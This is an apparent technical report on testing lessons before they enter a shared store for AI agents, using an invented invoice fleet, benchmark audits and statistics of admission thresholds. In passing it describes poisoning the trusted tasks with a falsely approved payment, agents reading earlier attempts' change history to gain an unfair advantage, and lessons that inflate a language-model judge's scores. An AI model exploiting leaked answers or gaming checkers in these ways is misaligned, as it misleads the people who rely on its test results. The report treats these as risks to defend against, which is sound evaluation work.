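OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the set. Human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to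 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

In an admission test, the kind of fault in the tasks matters as much as the number of faults. Agents fail an impossible task with or without the candidate lesson, so including it only reduces the lesson's measured effect. If 30 of 100 tasks are impossible, a lesson that raises success by 10 percentage points on the other 70 seems to raise it by only 7, and the operator may reject it. An over-strict checker can cause a false acceptance, because a lesson may pass by teaching agents the checker's quirks, such as a specific function name it requires.

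Weak checkers are probably the most dangerous. A checker that confirms the amount of a payment but not which account received it would pass the "migrated" supplier lesson every time. Weak checkers are also easy to miss, because they produce passes and people tend to investigate failures. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find many weak tests. In the second audit, human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. An operator should therefore have people read some successful runs as well as failed ones.

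### Finding tasks on which guidance makes a difference

Even with a perfect checker, a task is useless for judging lessons if agents do equally well on it whatever guidance they have. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Gain* when they tried to find out which skills a model no longer needs. They withheld each skill and scored the model on a task about it. A high score could mean that the model had mastered the skill's content or that the task had never required it.

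The model's own score can't separate these explanations, so Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks on other models, which they call *witnesses*. Write *A* for a witness's average score with the skill and *U* for its score without. They trusted a task only if, for at least one witness,

*A* − *U* > 0.1

Suppose the fleet's model scores 0.9 on a task with or without a certain skill. If a witness's score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when it receives the skill, the task depends on the skill's content, and the fleet's model must already have that content. If every witness also scores about 0.9 with or without it, the task is probably just easy.

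Of 1,165 tasks, each made for a different skill, 844 (72%) passed this check. Of the 424 tasks on which the main model scored at least 0.8 unaided, only 52.6% passed. On the rest, no witness gained noticeably from the skill. One witness confirmed 61% to 74% of the tasks that three witnesses confirmed together, and two confirmed 85% to 90%. Wang and colleagues recommend including a weaker model among the witnesses. Their strongest witness confirmed the fewest high-scoring tasks, presumably because it often didn't need the skill either.

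An operator can borrow the witnesses but should be careful about borrowing the tasks. Wang and colleagues had a language model write each task and its marking scheme from the text of the skill. If an operator did this with the supplier lesson, the marking scheme might well reward agents for paying the account in the latest email, because that is the lesson's advice. To choose trusted tasks, the operator should give the witnesses guidance it already knows is good, such as the accounts department's written procedures, and take the answers from reliable records.

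The witness check also selects only tasks on which guidance helps, but an admission test must detect harm too. Tasks that the fleet always passes can reveal a decline, even though they leave no room for improvement. Anthropic recommends keeping a separate group of these tasks, with a pass rate close to 100%, to detect when a change breaks something. The operator can check them by giving agents a deliberately bad lesson, such as one to skip the search for duplicate invoices, and confirming that the score falls. If neither good nor bad guidance changes the result, the task isn't worth running.

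One good task per subject isn't enough, however. Wang and colleagues found that a model's scores had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, when they repeated the same task, but only 0.41 when they switched to a different task for the same skill. Running three tasks once each produced wrong verdicts 11.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. These numbers come from open-weight models whose work a language model graded, but the result makes sense, since repeating a task can't correct for an unlucky choice of task.

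### Keeping the tasks away from the lesson writer

*Hippo* (2026) gives a small example of what can happen when the process that writes lessons sees the answers to tasks. One task asked which software projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The process could read this answer, and it wrote a lesson advising agents to return "N/A" if no project exceeded the threshold. The lesson is literally correct, but it doesn't explain how to check whether a project exceeds the threshold. Agents then retrieved it for three related tasks whose answers named projects, returned "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each.

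The developers later hid the answers and stopped the system from learning from lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and verify the counts, and all eight attempts at each of the three tasks succeeded. Because the developers made both changes together, the results don't show how much hiding the answers contributed.

In that case the leak caused visible failures. A leak from the trusted tasks is harder to notice because it raises the score. A lesson that contains the answers will pass the admission test even if it helps little on other tasks. Before turning a session into a task, the operator should remove it and any other sessions about the same invoice from the material for lessons. The distilling process shouldn't receive the test runs either. Each run should start in a clean environment, because Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading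 the change history from earlier attempts. Even without a leak, a set gradually becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because the operator keeps selecting lessons that happen to do well on it.

### Who should maintain the set

The operator has four plausible choices, which compare roughly as follows.

| Maintainer | Cost | Coverage | Conflict of interest | Route for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
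| Operator's staff | High, since every task takes skilled time | Good for known problems, weaker for customers' special cases | May want their own product or lessons to look good | A dishonest employee or a stolen staff account |
| Customers | Low for the operator, but customers must give their time | Excellent for their own work, patchy overall | Favour their own conventions, and may supply lessons too | Submitting a task with a false answer |
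| Outside body | Probably highest, including safe access to realistic data | Limited to the work it is shown, and slow to follow changes | Smaller, though the operator may be paying | The data the operator sends, or the body's own staff |
| Automatic selection from logs | Low per task once it works | Broad for common work, but omits whatever a program can't check | Inherits the interests of the people in the sessions | Open to anyone who can use the fleet |

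Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own tests and found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the infrastructure while experts in each field and product teams contributed most of the tasks. This also improves security, because an accounts clerk can propose a task without having permission to alter the program that scores it. The operator should still keep anyone responsible for producing lessons out of both groups.

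Customers often know the right answer when nobody else does. But their answers can conflict, as when the two hospital users meant different things by "last year", so a task has to state whose convention applies.

An outside body can keep the tasks secret even from the operator. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced by the US government's standards agency in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't access. The programme starts with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't cover invoices. But a fleet operator could make a similar arrangement with an auditor, who would test the agent with and without each lesson and send back the scores.

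The most detailed account of automatic selection is Meta's *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026). It starts with conversations in which a developer asked a coding assistant for a change that Meta later approved and merged. It then undoes the change in a copy of the current code, gives the agent the developer's original request, and checks the agent's work with tests that fail when the change is missing.

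Most of the work lies in discarding unsuitable candidates:

- They remove requests that mention the finished change by its number, because an agent could look it up.
- A language model sorts the rest by type and drops those that tests can't check, such as requests to explain code.
- An AI agent removes tests that have no real connection with the change.
- They run each remaining test three times without the change, treat the first two runs as a warm-up for the equipment, and keep the test only if the third run fails.

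Filtering reduced tens of thousands of candidates to 132 tasks. In a sample of 100 requests, the language model agreed with a human 87 times on whether tests could check the request, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Ten of its 13 mistakes discarded a usable task and three admitted an unsuitable one, which is better than the reverse. Using the model saves a lot of labour, but the tasks aren't a fair sample of the company's work because Jha and colleagues included only conversations with a single request.

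### Tampering through ordinary use

In Meta's system, an approved code change defines the correct answer, so the tests depend on the quality of the approvals. If the invoice fleet treated approved payments as correct, an attacker who got one false payment past a clerk would also have added a task with a false answer to the trusted set. The operator might then use that task to test a lesson from the attacker's sessions, and the lesson would pass. SkillClaw's nightly check is vulnerable to the same attack.

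An attacker can also skew the trusted set without falsifying anything. If the operator samples tasks by volume, a customer who sends thousands of simple invoices can crowd out other work. FLTrust's results on unbalanced root datasets show how much protection a skewed set can lose while ordinary performance still looks acceptable.

The best protection is to check every answer against a source that neither the agent nor the user could have changed, such as a signed contract or a phone call to a number already on file. The operator can also limit how many tasks come from any one customer, and exclude tasks from the accounts whose sessions produced the lesson under test. Excluding those accounts removes some of the most relevant tasks, so staff have to write substitutes.

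The stored tasks need protecting as well. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends giving each user or program access only to what its work requires, checking for tampering whenever an agent reads its memory, and keeping a version history that nobody can rewrite. This advice was written for agents' memories, but it applies equally to a file of answers.

### How a set goes out of date

A maintainer has to keep updating the set of trusted tasks as the software around it changes. At Meta, compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes last only days or weeks. Old code changes also become impossible to undo cleanly as other people edit the same files. Jha and colleagues therefore rebuild their benchmark regularly instead of preserving it. An operator could keep its tasks running on a frozen copy of the accounting system, but the tasks would then test agents on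 software that nobody uses any more.

Company rules change too. If the limit for payments without approval rises from €5,000 to €10,000, a checker that still uses the old limit will reject correct work.

Tasks become too easy as models improve. The leading score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As scores approach the maximum, only the hardest tasks can still show a gain. Anthropic warns that large improvements in ability look small at that point.

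The value of a lesson can fall as well. Jha and colleagues gave agents files of developers' notes on coding conventions and other local knowledge, similar to what a lesson contains. The files raised the success rate of an agent with basic tools by 6.4 percentage points. They didn't help an agent with roughly three times as many tools, and could make it slightly worse, apparently because that agent could already find most of the information itself. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and tools that was tested.

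Answers to test tasks also leak. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A private set of invoices is much less likely to end up in training data, but its answers can still leak if a test agent can search the live accounts and see how the original invoices were settled.

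### Customers whose work is rare

Weighting tasks by their share of the work gives a good estimate of the fleet's average gain, but this average can hide serious harm to a small customer. Suppose a customer accounts for 0.5% of the work. A lesson raises success by 1 percentage point for everyone else and lowers it by 50 points for this customer. The average gain is

0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 50 = 0.745 points

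so the lesson looks good. In a set of 200 tasks chosen in proportion to the work, this customer would have just one.

The operator can include a minimum number of trusted tasks for each customer, or each group of similar customers, and reject any lesson that clearly harms one of them. A bad result on only a few tasks may be due to chance, so the operator should usually test more before rejecting the lesson. If the harm is real, the operator may still be able to use the lesson for only the customers it helps.

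Customers with rare work can also miss out on useful lessons. The system in *Teaching the Harness* (2026) tests each candidate lesson on up to four tasks from the same category and rejects it if there are none. It also measures the lesson's effect on up to two tasks from other categories, but only records the result, so harm there doesn't prevent admission. Rejecting candidates that have no matching tasks is cautious, but a customer whose work falls outside every category would never benefit from a new lesson. A fairer rule would be to hold these candidates and ask somebody to write matching tasks. Writing them costs as much for a small customer as for a large one, and the operator has to decide in advance whether to pay for it.

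### A maintenance plan for the invoice fleet

This plan, like the company, is invented. The operator builds a set of 400 tasks, with 280 chosen to match the mix of the fleet's work, 80 reserved for rare types of work and small customers, and 40 taken from recent failures. The operator then weights the results as described above.

A two-person test team owns the checkers and the simulated accounting system. Accounts clerks write most of the tasks, and two clerks must solve each one independently and agree on the answer before the task enters the set. Customers can suggest tasks, but a clerk confirms the answer from records that the customer didn't supply. An outside auditor keeps another 50 tasks hidden from the operator and uses them to test the whole lesson store every three months.

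| Person or program | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | All 400 tasks and answers | Checkers and the simulated system, if a second person approves |
| Clerks | Tasks they write or review | Tasks and answers, if a second clerk approves |
| Customers | Their own suggestions | Nothing after submission |
| Distilling process and its developers | Whether each lesson passed | Nothing |
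| Agent under test | The task, but not the answer | Its own temporary copy of the system |
| Outside auditor | Everything | Its own 50 tasks |

The system records every change in a history that nobody can edit. AWS warns that organisations often set access rights once and never look at them again, so the test team reviews who has access every three months and removes people who have changed jobs.

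The clerks replace the 40 oldest tasks each month, so no task stays for more than ten months. If a task takes three hours to write and one hour to check, the replacements take 160 hours a month, or about one full-time job. The clerks also replace a task immediately if its answer leaks or a change in company policy makes the checker wrong. Retired tasks go to the developers of the distilling process, who can use them for practice. The operator never changes the set during a comparison, since the effect of a different mix of tasks could be mistaken for an effect of the lesson.

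A new model requires more than the monthly renewal. Wang and colleagues tested whether each of four models could do without a given skill, and the verdicts for any two models differed on 14% to 23% of the skills. Repeating the runs with the same model changed only 5% to 9% of the verdicts, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the models.

When the invoice fleet switches to a new model, the test team first runs all 400 tasks without any lessons. Tasks that the new model always passes move to the group that can only detect harm, and the clerks write harder replacements. The team then repeats the checks with good and deliberately bad guidance, and retests the existing lessons from most to least used. Any lesson that affects where money goes stays switched off until it passes again. The team follows the same procedure after a major change to the agents' tools.

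## Running the test with and without the lesson

An admission test is informative only if nothing but the candidate lesson differs between the runs with it and the runs without it. Suppose the invoice fleet's distilling process proposes this invented lesson:

> Before posting a credit note, find the invoice it refers to and use that invoice's exchange rate.

### The procedure and the acceptance rule

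1. Freeze the model, its instructions, its tools and the method that retrieves lessons. Make two copies of the lesson store, one as it stands (*B*) and one with the candidate added (*B* + *m*). If the candidate changes or deletes an existing lesson, make that change in the second copy instead.
2. Have agents do each of the *n* trusted tasks *r* times with each copy. Start every run in a fresh copy of the simulated accounting system.
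3. Score every run with the task's checker, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. For each task *i*, subtract the average score without the lesson from the average score with it. This is the paired difference, *d*ᵢ.
5. Average the paired differences over all the tasks. The result, *ĝ*, is an estimate of the lesson's true gain *g*.
6. Compare *ĝ* with a threshold *ρ* chosen beforehand.

As a formula,

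*ĝ* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

and the operator should

- admit the lesson if *ĝ* ≥ *ρ*
- hold it for more testing if 0 < *ĝ* < *ρ*
- reject it if *ĝ* ≤ 0

If the trusted tasks don't match the fleet's mix of work, a weighted average replaces the plain one. Here is the arithmetic for four tasks with three runs each.

| Task | Passes without the lesson | Passes with it | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
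| Ordinary invoice | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Credit note | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2/3 |
| Foreign currency | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −1/3 |
| Suspected duplicate | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1/3 |

The average is (0 + 2/3 − 1/3 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.17, a gain of 17 percentage points. Four tasks are far too few to rely on. VALVE, the system that Li and colleagues built for coding agents, runs 50 tasks three times in each condition and admits a proposal if *ĝ* is at least 0.02, which is three extra successes in 150 runs. VALVE has no "hold" and rejects everything below the threshold.

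Holding a lesson is useful when it looks promising but few tasks are relevant to it. The operator can then write and run more credit-note tasks. The operator should decide in advance how much extra testing a held lesson gets, because even a worthless lesson will eventually pass if the operator keeps retesting it.

Using the same tasks in both conditions removes a large source of error. If agents always passed half of all invoice tasks and always failed the other half, and the candidate lesson had no effect, the measured difference on the same 50 tasks would be exactly zero. If the operator instead drew a separate random set of 50 for each condition, one set would usually contain more of the easy tasks, and the difference would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

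Pairing doesn't remove the random variation between runs of the same task. The system in *Teaching the Harness* reduces this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This makes sense only if the deployed agents also run at zero, because otherwise the operator is testing a different configuration from the one customers use.

Freezing the store matters because many agents write to their memory as they work. Notes from an agent's first attempt could help it on the second, and the operator would credit the improvement to the candidate lesson. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, prevent this in a benchmark for agents that learn to trade in real and simulated markets. They keep the model and tools fixed, make read-only copies of the agent's lessons at intervals, and test the agent with each copy on market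 episodes it never learns from. They compare its results with those of an agent that never updates its lessons, and with its own results without access to its stored lessons. Both comparisons match runs by episode and repeat number.

The operator should also mix runs with and without the lesson. If all the runs without the lesson took place in the morning and all the runs with it in the afternoon, an exchange-rate service failure that afternoon would make the lesson look harmful.

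The choice of where to run the test is partly a safety decision. Ma and colleagues run SkillClaw's tests at night in users' idle environments so that they reflect real deployment conditions. But an untested candidate may be unsafe, and testing it in a live system could cause real harm, such as leading an agent to overwrite a supplier's bank details.

### How many runs a test takes

With 50 tasks, three attempts and two conditions, each candidate costs

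50 × 3 × 2 = 300 runs

Half of these runs measure the current store, which stays the same until the operator admits something. The operator can record that score and reuse it, so each new candidate needs only 150 runs. When a candidate passes, its score replaces the recorded one. For the 61 or so proposals in an average VALVE run, this would take about 9,300 agent runs instead of 18,300. The test takes a lot of time either way. VALVE took 122 hours per experiment on average, compared with 51 hours without the test.

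When the operator reuses a recorded score, any luck in it affects every later comparison. Suppose agents with the current store have a true success rate of 60% but scored 57% when the operator measured them. A worthless lesson that scores 60% then seems to gain three points and passes. Until a candidate passes, each new one is compared with the same low score. After one passes, the opposite error, rejecting a useful lesson, becomes more likely, because the passing candidate has often been lucky and the next one is compared with its inflated score. A recorded score also goes out of date if the model's provider changes the model without notice.

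A sensible compromise is to screen candidates against the recorded score, then run both conditions again for those that pass. If five of 61 pass, the confirmation takes 1,500 runs, and the total is still well below 18,300. The new runs can correct false acceptances caused by a low recorded score, but they don't recover good lessons that the operator has already rejected because the recorded score was high.

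### The choices that published systems make

Systems that test their lessons differ in how they do it. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's guidance in a single document and has a separate model edit it. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps one document, but combines edits from several clients that keep their sessions private. The table compares these two systems with SkillClaw, VALVE and Student-Aware Teaching (from *Teaching the Harness*), in which a stronger model writes skills for a weaker one.

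| System | Candidate | Compared with | Tasks | Scored by | Admits if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw | New version of one skill | Old version | Relevant tasks from the day's user sessions | Language model | Better |
| SkillOpt | Several edits to one document | Current document | Fixed held-out set | The benchmark's own scoring | Strictly higher |
| VALVE | Up to six lessons at once | Current store | Fixed set of 50 | Program tests | At least 2 points higher |
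| Student-Aware Teaching | One skill | Empty store | One to four of the same type | Program | Higher by any amount |
| FedSkillGit | Merged edits from several clients | Current document's recorded score | Every client's validation set | The dataset's own scoring | No lower |

None of these choices is right for every fleet, and each has its own way of going wrong.

### Comparing with the current store or an empty one

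Student-Aware Teaching runs each task once with only the candidate lesson and once with no lessons. This shows whether the lesson is useful by itself, but the operator wants to know whether it improves the agents' existing store. Suppose the invoice fleet's success rates on credit notes are as follows.

| Store | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Empty | 60% |
| Candidate alone | 70% |
| Current store | 72% |
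| Current store and candidate | 72% |

The candidate gains 10 points when added to an empty store but nothing when added to the current store, probably because an existing lesson already gives the same advice. If the candidate contradicted an existing lesson, adding it to the current store could lower the score below 72%, and a test with an empty store would not reveal the drop. *Teaching the Harness* acknowledges this limitation and evaluates complete libraries separately. Its libraries keep at most two active skills per task type, so skills have fewer chances to conflict than in a store of thousands.

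The empty store does have advantages. Its score doesn't change as the operator admits lessons, and the verdict doesn't depend on which of two similar lessons arrived first. It can also expose a bad lesson that repeats one already in the current store. Adding a near-copy to the current store changes the score little, because agents are already following the bad advice, but adding it to an empty store would lower the score.

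The comparison with the current store should decide admission because it matches the definition of *g*. If the result is close to zero, it is also useful to run the test with the candidate alone. A lesson that helps alone but adds nothing to the store is a duplicate, and the operator can keep whichever version is clearer.

### Testing one lesson or a batch

VALVE can propose three general principles and three specific procedures after one bug-fixing task, and it accepts or rejects them together. SkillOpt also tests several changes together. The agent works through some training tasks with the current document, and the editing model studies the successes and failures in small groups, proposes additions, deletions and replacements, then merges and ranks them. The system applies only the best few, up to a limit that usually shrinks during training, and tests the resulting document on tasks outside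 the training set.

Yang and colleagues set this limit because large rewrites can erase rules that work. When SkillOpt rejects a document, it shows the editing model the failed edits and the resulting fall in score, so the model can avoid repeating them. The editing model also learns something from this feedback about what scores well on the held-out tasks, so an operator that copies the idea loses some of the separation between its trusted tasks and its lesson writer.

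Testing lessons as a batch takes little compute, and it's the only fair test of lessons that depend on each other, such as a procedure and the script it calls. But a good lesson can get a bad one admitted to the store. If one lesson raises success by 4 points and another lowers it by 1, the pair gains about 3 points and passes VALVE's threshold. A harmful lesson can also cause a useful one in the same batch to be rejected.

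Testing six lessons separately against a recorded baseline takes 900 runs, while testing them as one batch takes 150. The operator can avoid most of the extra runs by testing individual lessons only in batches that pass. To do this, the operator removes each lesson in turn and repeats the test, which takes 900 runs per passing batch of six. If five of 61 batches pass, this increases the total number of runs by about half.

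After one VALVE experiment, Li and colleagues tested each of the 26 lessons in the finished store by giving agents one lesson at a time on 100 tasks that had played no part in admission. Agents scored higher with any one of the lessons than with none, so this store contained no obviously harmful lessons. But the smallest gain was 0.33 points, or one extra success in 300 runs, so some of the lessons may well have been useless.

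### Forcing the lesson into the context or leaving it to retrieval

SkillOpt always puts its document into the agent's context, so it has no retrieval step. Most shared stores are too large for that. In VALVE, a program ranks the stored lessons by similarity to the task and gives the agent the best matches, and it does the same during the test. In SkillClaw, the agents see a catalogue and choose which skills to open.

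An operator who forces the candidate lesson into an agent's context can learn whether the advice works when the agent reads it, but not whether agents will ever find the lesson in the store or whether it will displace a better one. If the retrieval program always supplies five lessons, each new one it selects pushes another out.

Leaving retrieval in place measures all of this together, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the credit-note lesson raises success by 30 points whenever an agent reads it. If the program retrieves it on 5 of the 50 trusted tasks, the average gain is

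5/50 × 30 = 3 points

and the lesson passes a 2-point threshold. If the program retrieves it on only three tasks, the gain is 1.8 points and the lesson fails, although the advice is just as good. The operator should therefore record which lessons the agent received in each run. A low score might mean that the lesson needs a better description rather than better advice.

The same lessons can help or hurt a model depending on how the system delivers them. *Teaching the Harness* reports that one small model, Qwen3-8B, never chose a skill from its menu in 120 runs and so gained nothing. When the system delivered the skills automatically, the model gained 15 points. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills and lost 14.2 when it received the whole library. Stronger models may be better at choosing skills and ignoring irrelevant ones, but an operator should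 test with the delivery method that its fleet uses.

The main result should include every run, even those in which the agent didn't open the lesson. If the agent decides during the task whether to open it, it may do so only when it is already struggling. The runs with the lesson would then be the difficult ones, and counting only those could make a good lesson look harmful. A forced test is a good additional check, and on unrelated tasks it shows how much harm the lesson does when the retrieval program supplies it by mistake.

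### Testing only on matched tasks or on unrelated ones too

Matched tasks are the kind the lesson is meant to improve. They show a benefit fastest, because the result isn't diluted by tasks the lesson doesn't affect. They are also the least likely to reveal that a lesson affects tasks it wasn't meant for.

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a system in which agents share changes to their skills. The agents had to compare two versions of a dataset and report what had been added, changed or removed. One agent's library received a copy of another agent's table of output field names for subjects such as shops, departments and schools. The next task was about computer hardware, and its instructions called for a field named "decommissioned_servers". The agent relied on the table, found no entry for hardware, used the general name "removed_ids" and failed.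 Another agent that had never received the table took the name from the instructions and succeeded. A test on the subjects in the table would probably not have revealed the problem.

Student-Aware Teaching logs its results on unrelated tasks without acting on them, and its tests on matched tasks are very small. Of the 12 skills with complete records in the main experiments, the system admitted eight after testing each on a single task, run once with the skill and once without. If an agent passes such a task half the time whatever guidance it has, and the two runs are independent, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that it will fail without a useless skill and pass with it, so that the skill enters the library. The temperature of zero should make such lucky results rarer, but it can't make up for the lack of variety in the tests. The system tested every renaming skill on the same file-renaming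 task, the only one it had for these tests.

VALVE's fixed set avoids the choice by testing every proposal on the same 50 tasks from one software project. This gives some protection against harm elsewhere in the project, but a narrow lesson may be relevant to only one or two of the tasks. An operator with more varied work can use both kinds and set a separate condition for each:

*ĝ*(matched) ≥ *ρ* and *ĝ*(unrelated) ≥ −*κ*

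Here *κ* is the largest measured loss on unrelated tasks that the operator will tolerate. It has to be above zero, since chance alone will make some harmless lessons look slightly harmful.

### Using a program or a language model to judge the results

VALVE and Student-Aware Teaching score runs with programs, such as software tests or a script that compares the final stock levels with the correct ones. In SkillClaw, a language model compares the results of the old and new skills on overall success and how stably the agent worked. The language model can therefore judge work with no single right answer, such as a letter to a supplier.

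Ma and colleagues weaken their experiments by using the same model, Qwen3-Max, to do the tasks, write the candidate skills and judge the results. If the model handles exchange rates incorrectly, it may write a wrong lesson, follow it and approve the outcome. A lesson can also improve the score by changing how agents describe their work. For example, an instruction to end every task with a confident summary might lead the judge to give higher scores without making the payments more accurate.

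A checking program can be unreliable too. In some of the mathematics experiments in *Teaching the Harness*, the checker accepted any answer that contained the correct one. If the correct answer was 12, it would accept "112" or "either 12 or 15". The paper points out that this rule applied to agents with and without skills, but the comparison could still be unfair, because a skill that told agents to list several possible answers would raise the score.

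For the invoice fleet, a program should judge everything it can check, including the amount, the account and any unexpected changes. A language model can then compare the letters, provided it isn't the model that wrote the lesson, isn't told which letter came from the run with the lesson, and can't overrule a failed payment check. Accounts clerks should read a sample of the letters to see whether they agree with the model's judgments.

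### Merged edits and systems that skip the test

When several sources change the same guidance, the operator can test each change before merging or test the merged version. FedSkillGit tests after merging but before release. In the main experiments, three of ten clients work on their own tasks in each round and propose edits to particular rules. Software removes private information from the edits, and a language model on the server deletes duplicates, rejects invalid edits and writes a merged document. All ten clients then try this document on their own validation tasks and return only their success rates. The server combines these into one score *s* and publishes the new document if

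*s*(new) ≥ *s*(current)

Testing the merged version makes sense because edits that work separately may conflict. But as with batch tests generally, one score doesn't show which edit helped or hurt.

According to the abstract of Lan and colleagues' paper, an edit must improve the score, but the "≥" in the formula also allows a tie, so an edit that makes no difference on the validation tasks can enter the document. The lesson about "migrated" suppliers could enter this way if no client's tasks included such a supplier. A threshold above zero would normally reject that lesson as useless, unless chance or a good edit in the same batch raised the score.

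Besides checking the average success rate, the server could refuse any document that clearly harms one client, since it receives every client's rate. It would have to be able to trust the clients to report honestly.

FederatedSkill doesn't run a performance test before or after merging. Each client sends the server its proposed changes and the score from the task that led to them, and an AI agent uses both to write a separate library for every client. The agent is instructed to favour changes that come with a perfect score, but the client earned that score with the old library, before the change existed. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent could do the task without the new lesson. It doesn't show how the lesson affects other clients. The merging agent must also run a script that validates the library, but this check doesn't involve agents doing tasks with it.

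Some clients did worse on particular types of work after merging, including the agent that received the table of field names. Yang and colleagues suggest checking, before sharing such a table, whether it covers the subject of the next task. A paired run could detect this problem without anyone anticipating it, if the trusted tasks included a new subject. Yang and colleagues assume that all clients are trustworthy and leave malicious changes to later work.

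The hospital-database agent and Anthropic's "dreaming" process also admit lessons without requiring a performance test. In FederatedSkill, the server can repair a bad skill in response to a client's later scores, but by then the agent has already used the skill on real work.

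## Choosing the number of tasks and the threshold, and reusing the tasks

A paired comparison gives a measured gain *ĝ*, which would differ if the operator picked other tasks or ran the same ones again. The right number of tasks and the right threshold *ρ* both depend on how far *ĝ* usually is from the true gain *g*.

### How far luck moves a measured gain

Paired differences vary from task to task for two reasons. A lesson may really help more on some tasks than on others, and an agent may pass or fail any task by luck. With *r* attempts in each condition, the variance of the differences is

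σ² = *V*(effect) + *V*(luck) / *r*

where *V*(effect) is the variation in the lesson's true effect and *V*(luck) is the variation that luck would cause with a single attempt. The typical distance between *ĝ* and *g*, called the standard error, is

√(σ² / *n*)

for *n* tasks. Halving it therefore takes four times as many tasks.

Li and colleagues pooled 24,600 paired differences from VALVE's experiments, with three attempts per condition, and found a variance of about 0.025. For VALVE's 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.025 / 50) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. VALVE's threshold of 2 points is less than one standard error, so a worthless lesson can easily be admitted by chance.

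Other measurements suggest that this variance isn't unusual. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports repeated runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks, with four attempts at each. The difference between two conditions had a standard error of 1.44 points from chance alone, or a variance of about 0.027 per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. An operator can measure the chance variation in its own tests by comparing the current store with itself, since any difference must be due to chance.

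If *ĝ* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around *g*, the chances of passing VALVE's test are as follows.

| True effect of the lesson | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Loses 5 points | 0.1% |
| Loses 2 points | 4% |
| None | 19% |
| Gains 2 points | 50% |
| Gains 5 points | 91% |

Under a normal approximation, a lesson with no effect passes 19% of the time, because the threshold is 2 / 2.24 = 0.89 standard errors above zero. The real rate is probably closer to 23%, because the score changes in steps of one success in 150 runs and exactly three extra successes are enough to pass.

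Suppose the distilling process proposes 100 useless lessons and the operator tests each one with new runs in both conditions. About 19 will pass. Their measured gains will average 3.2 points, because only those that scored well by chance pass, and an operator who added up these gains would expect an improvement of about 60 points from lessons that do nothing. If instead 90 of the 100 are useless and ten gain 5 points each, about 17 useless lessons and nine good ones will pass, so about two-thirds of the lessons added to the store will be useless.

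*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports this accumulation in small language models that revised their own instructions and kept any revision that raised their score on 40 reused problems. When no real improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and the weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse.

VALVE seems to have done better than its threshold would suggest. The smallest gain it accepted in each run averaged 5.8 points, which a useless lesson would reach only about once in 200 tests. Most of the accepted proposals were therefore probably real improvements, but the 2-point threshold contributed little to this.

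### Choosing acceptable error rates

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. Adding tasks can reduce both. The table keeps the variance at 0.025.

| Tasks | Threshold | No effect: passes | Gains 2 points: passes | Gains 5 points: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | 19% | 50% | 91% |
| 50 | 3.7 points | 5% | 22% | 72% |
| 200 | 2 points | 4% | 50% | over 99% |
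| 400 | 1.3 points | 5% | 81% | over 99% |

A lesson whose true gain equals the threshold passes half the time however many tasks the operator runs. The threshold should therefore be lower than the smallest gain the operator wants to catch. To admit useless lessons at most 5% of the time and catch a gain *g* 80% of the time, the operator needs about

*n* = σ² × (1.64 + 0.84)² / *g*²

tasks, where 1.64 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for those two rates. For a gain of 2 points this is about 390 tasks, and for a gain of 1 point it is more than 1,500.

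These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Ten groups of five nearly identical invoices provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for such groups. If a lesson's results on tasks in the same group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 50 invoices provide about as much information as 28 independent ones.

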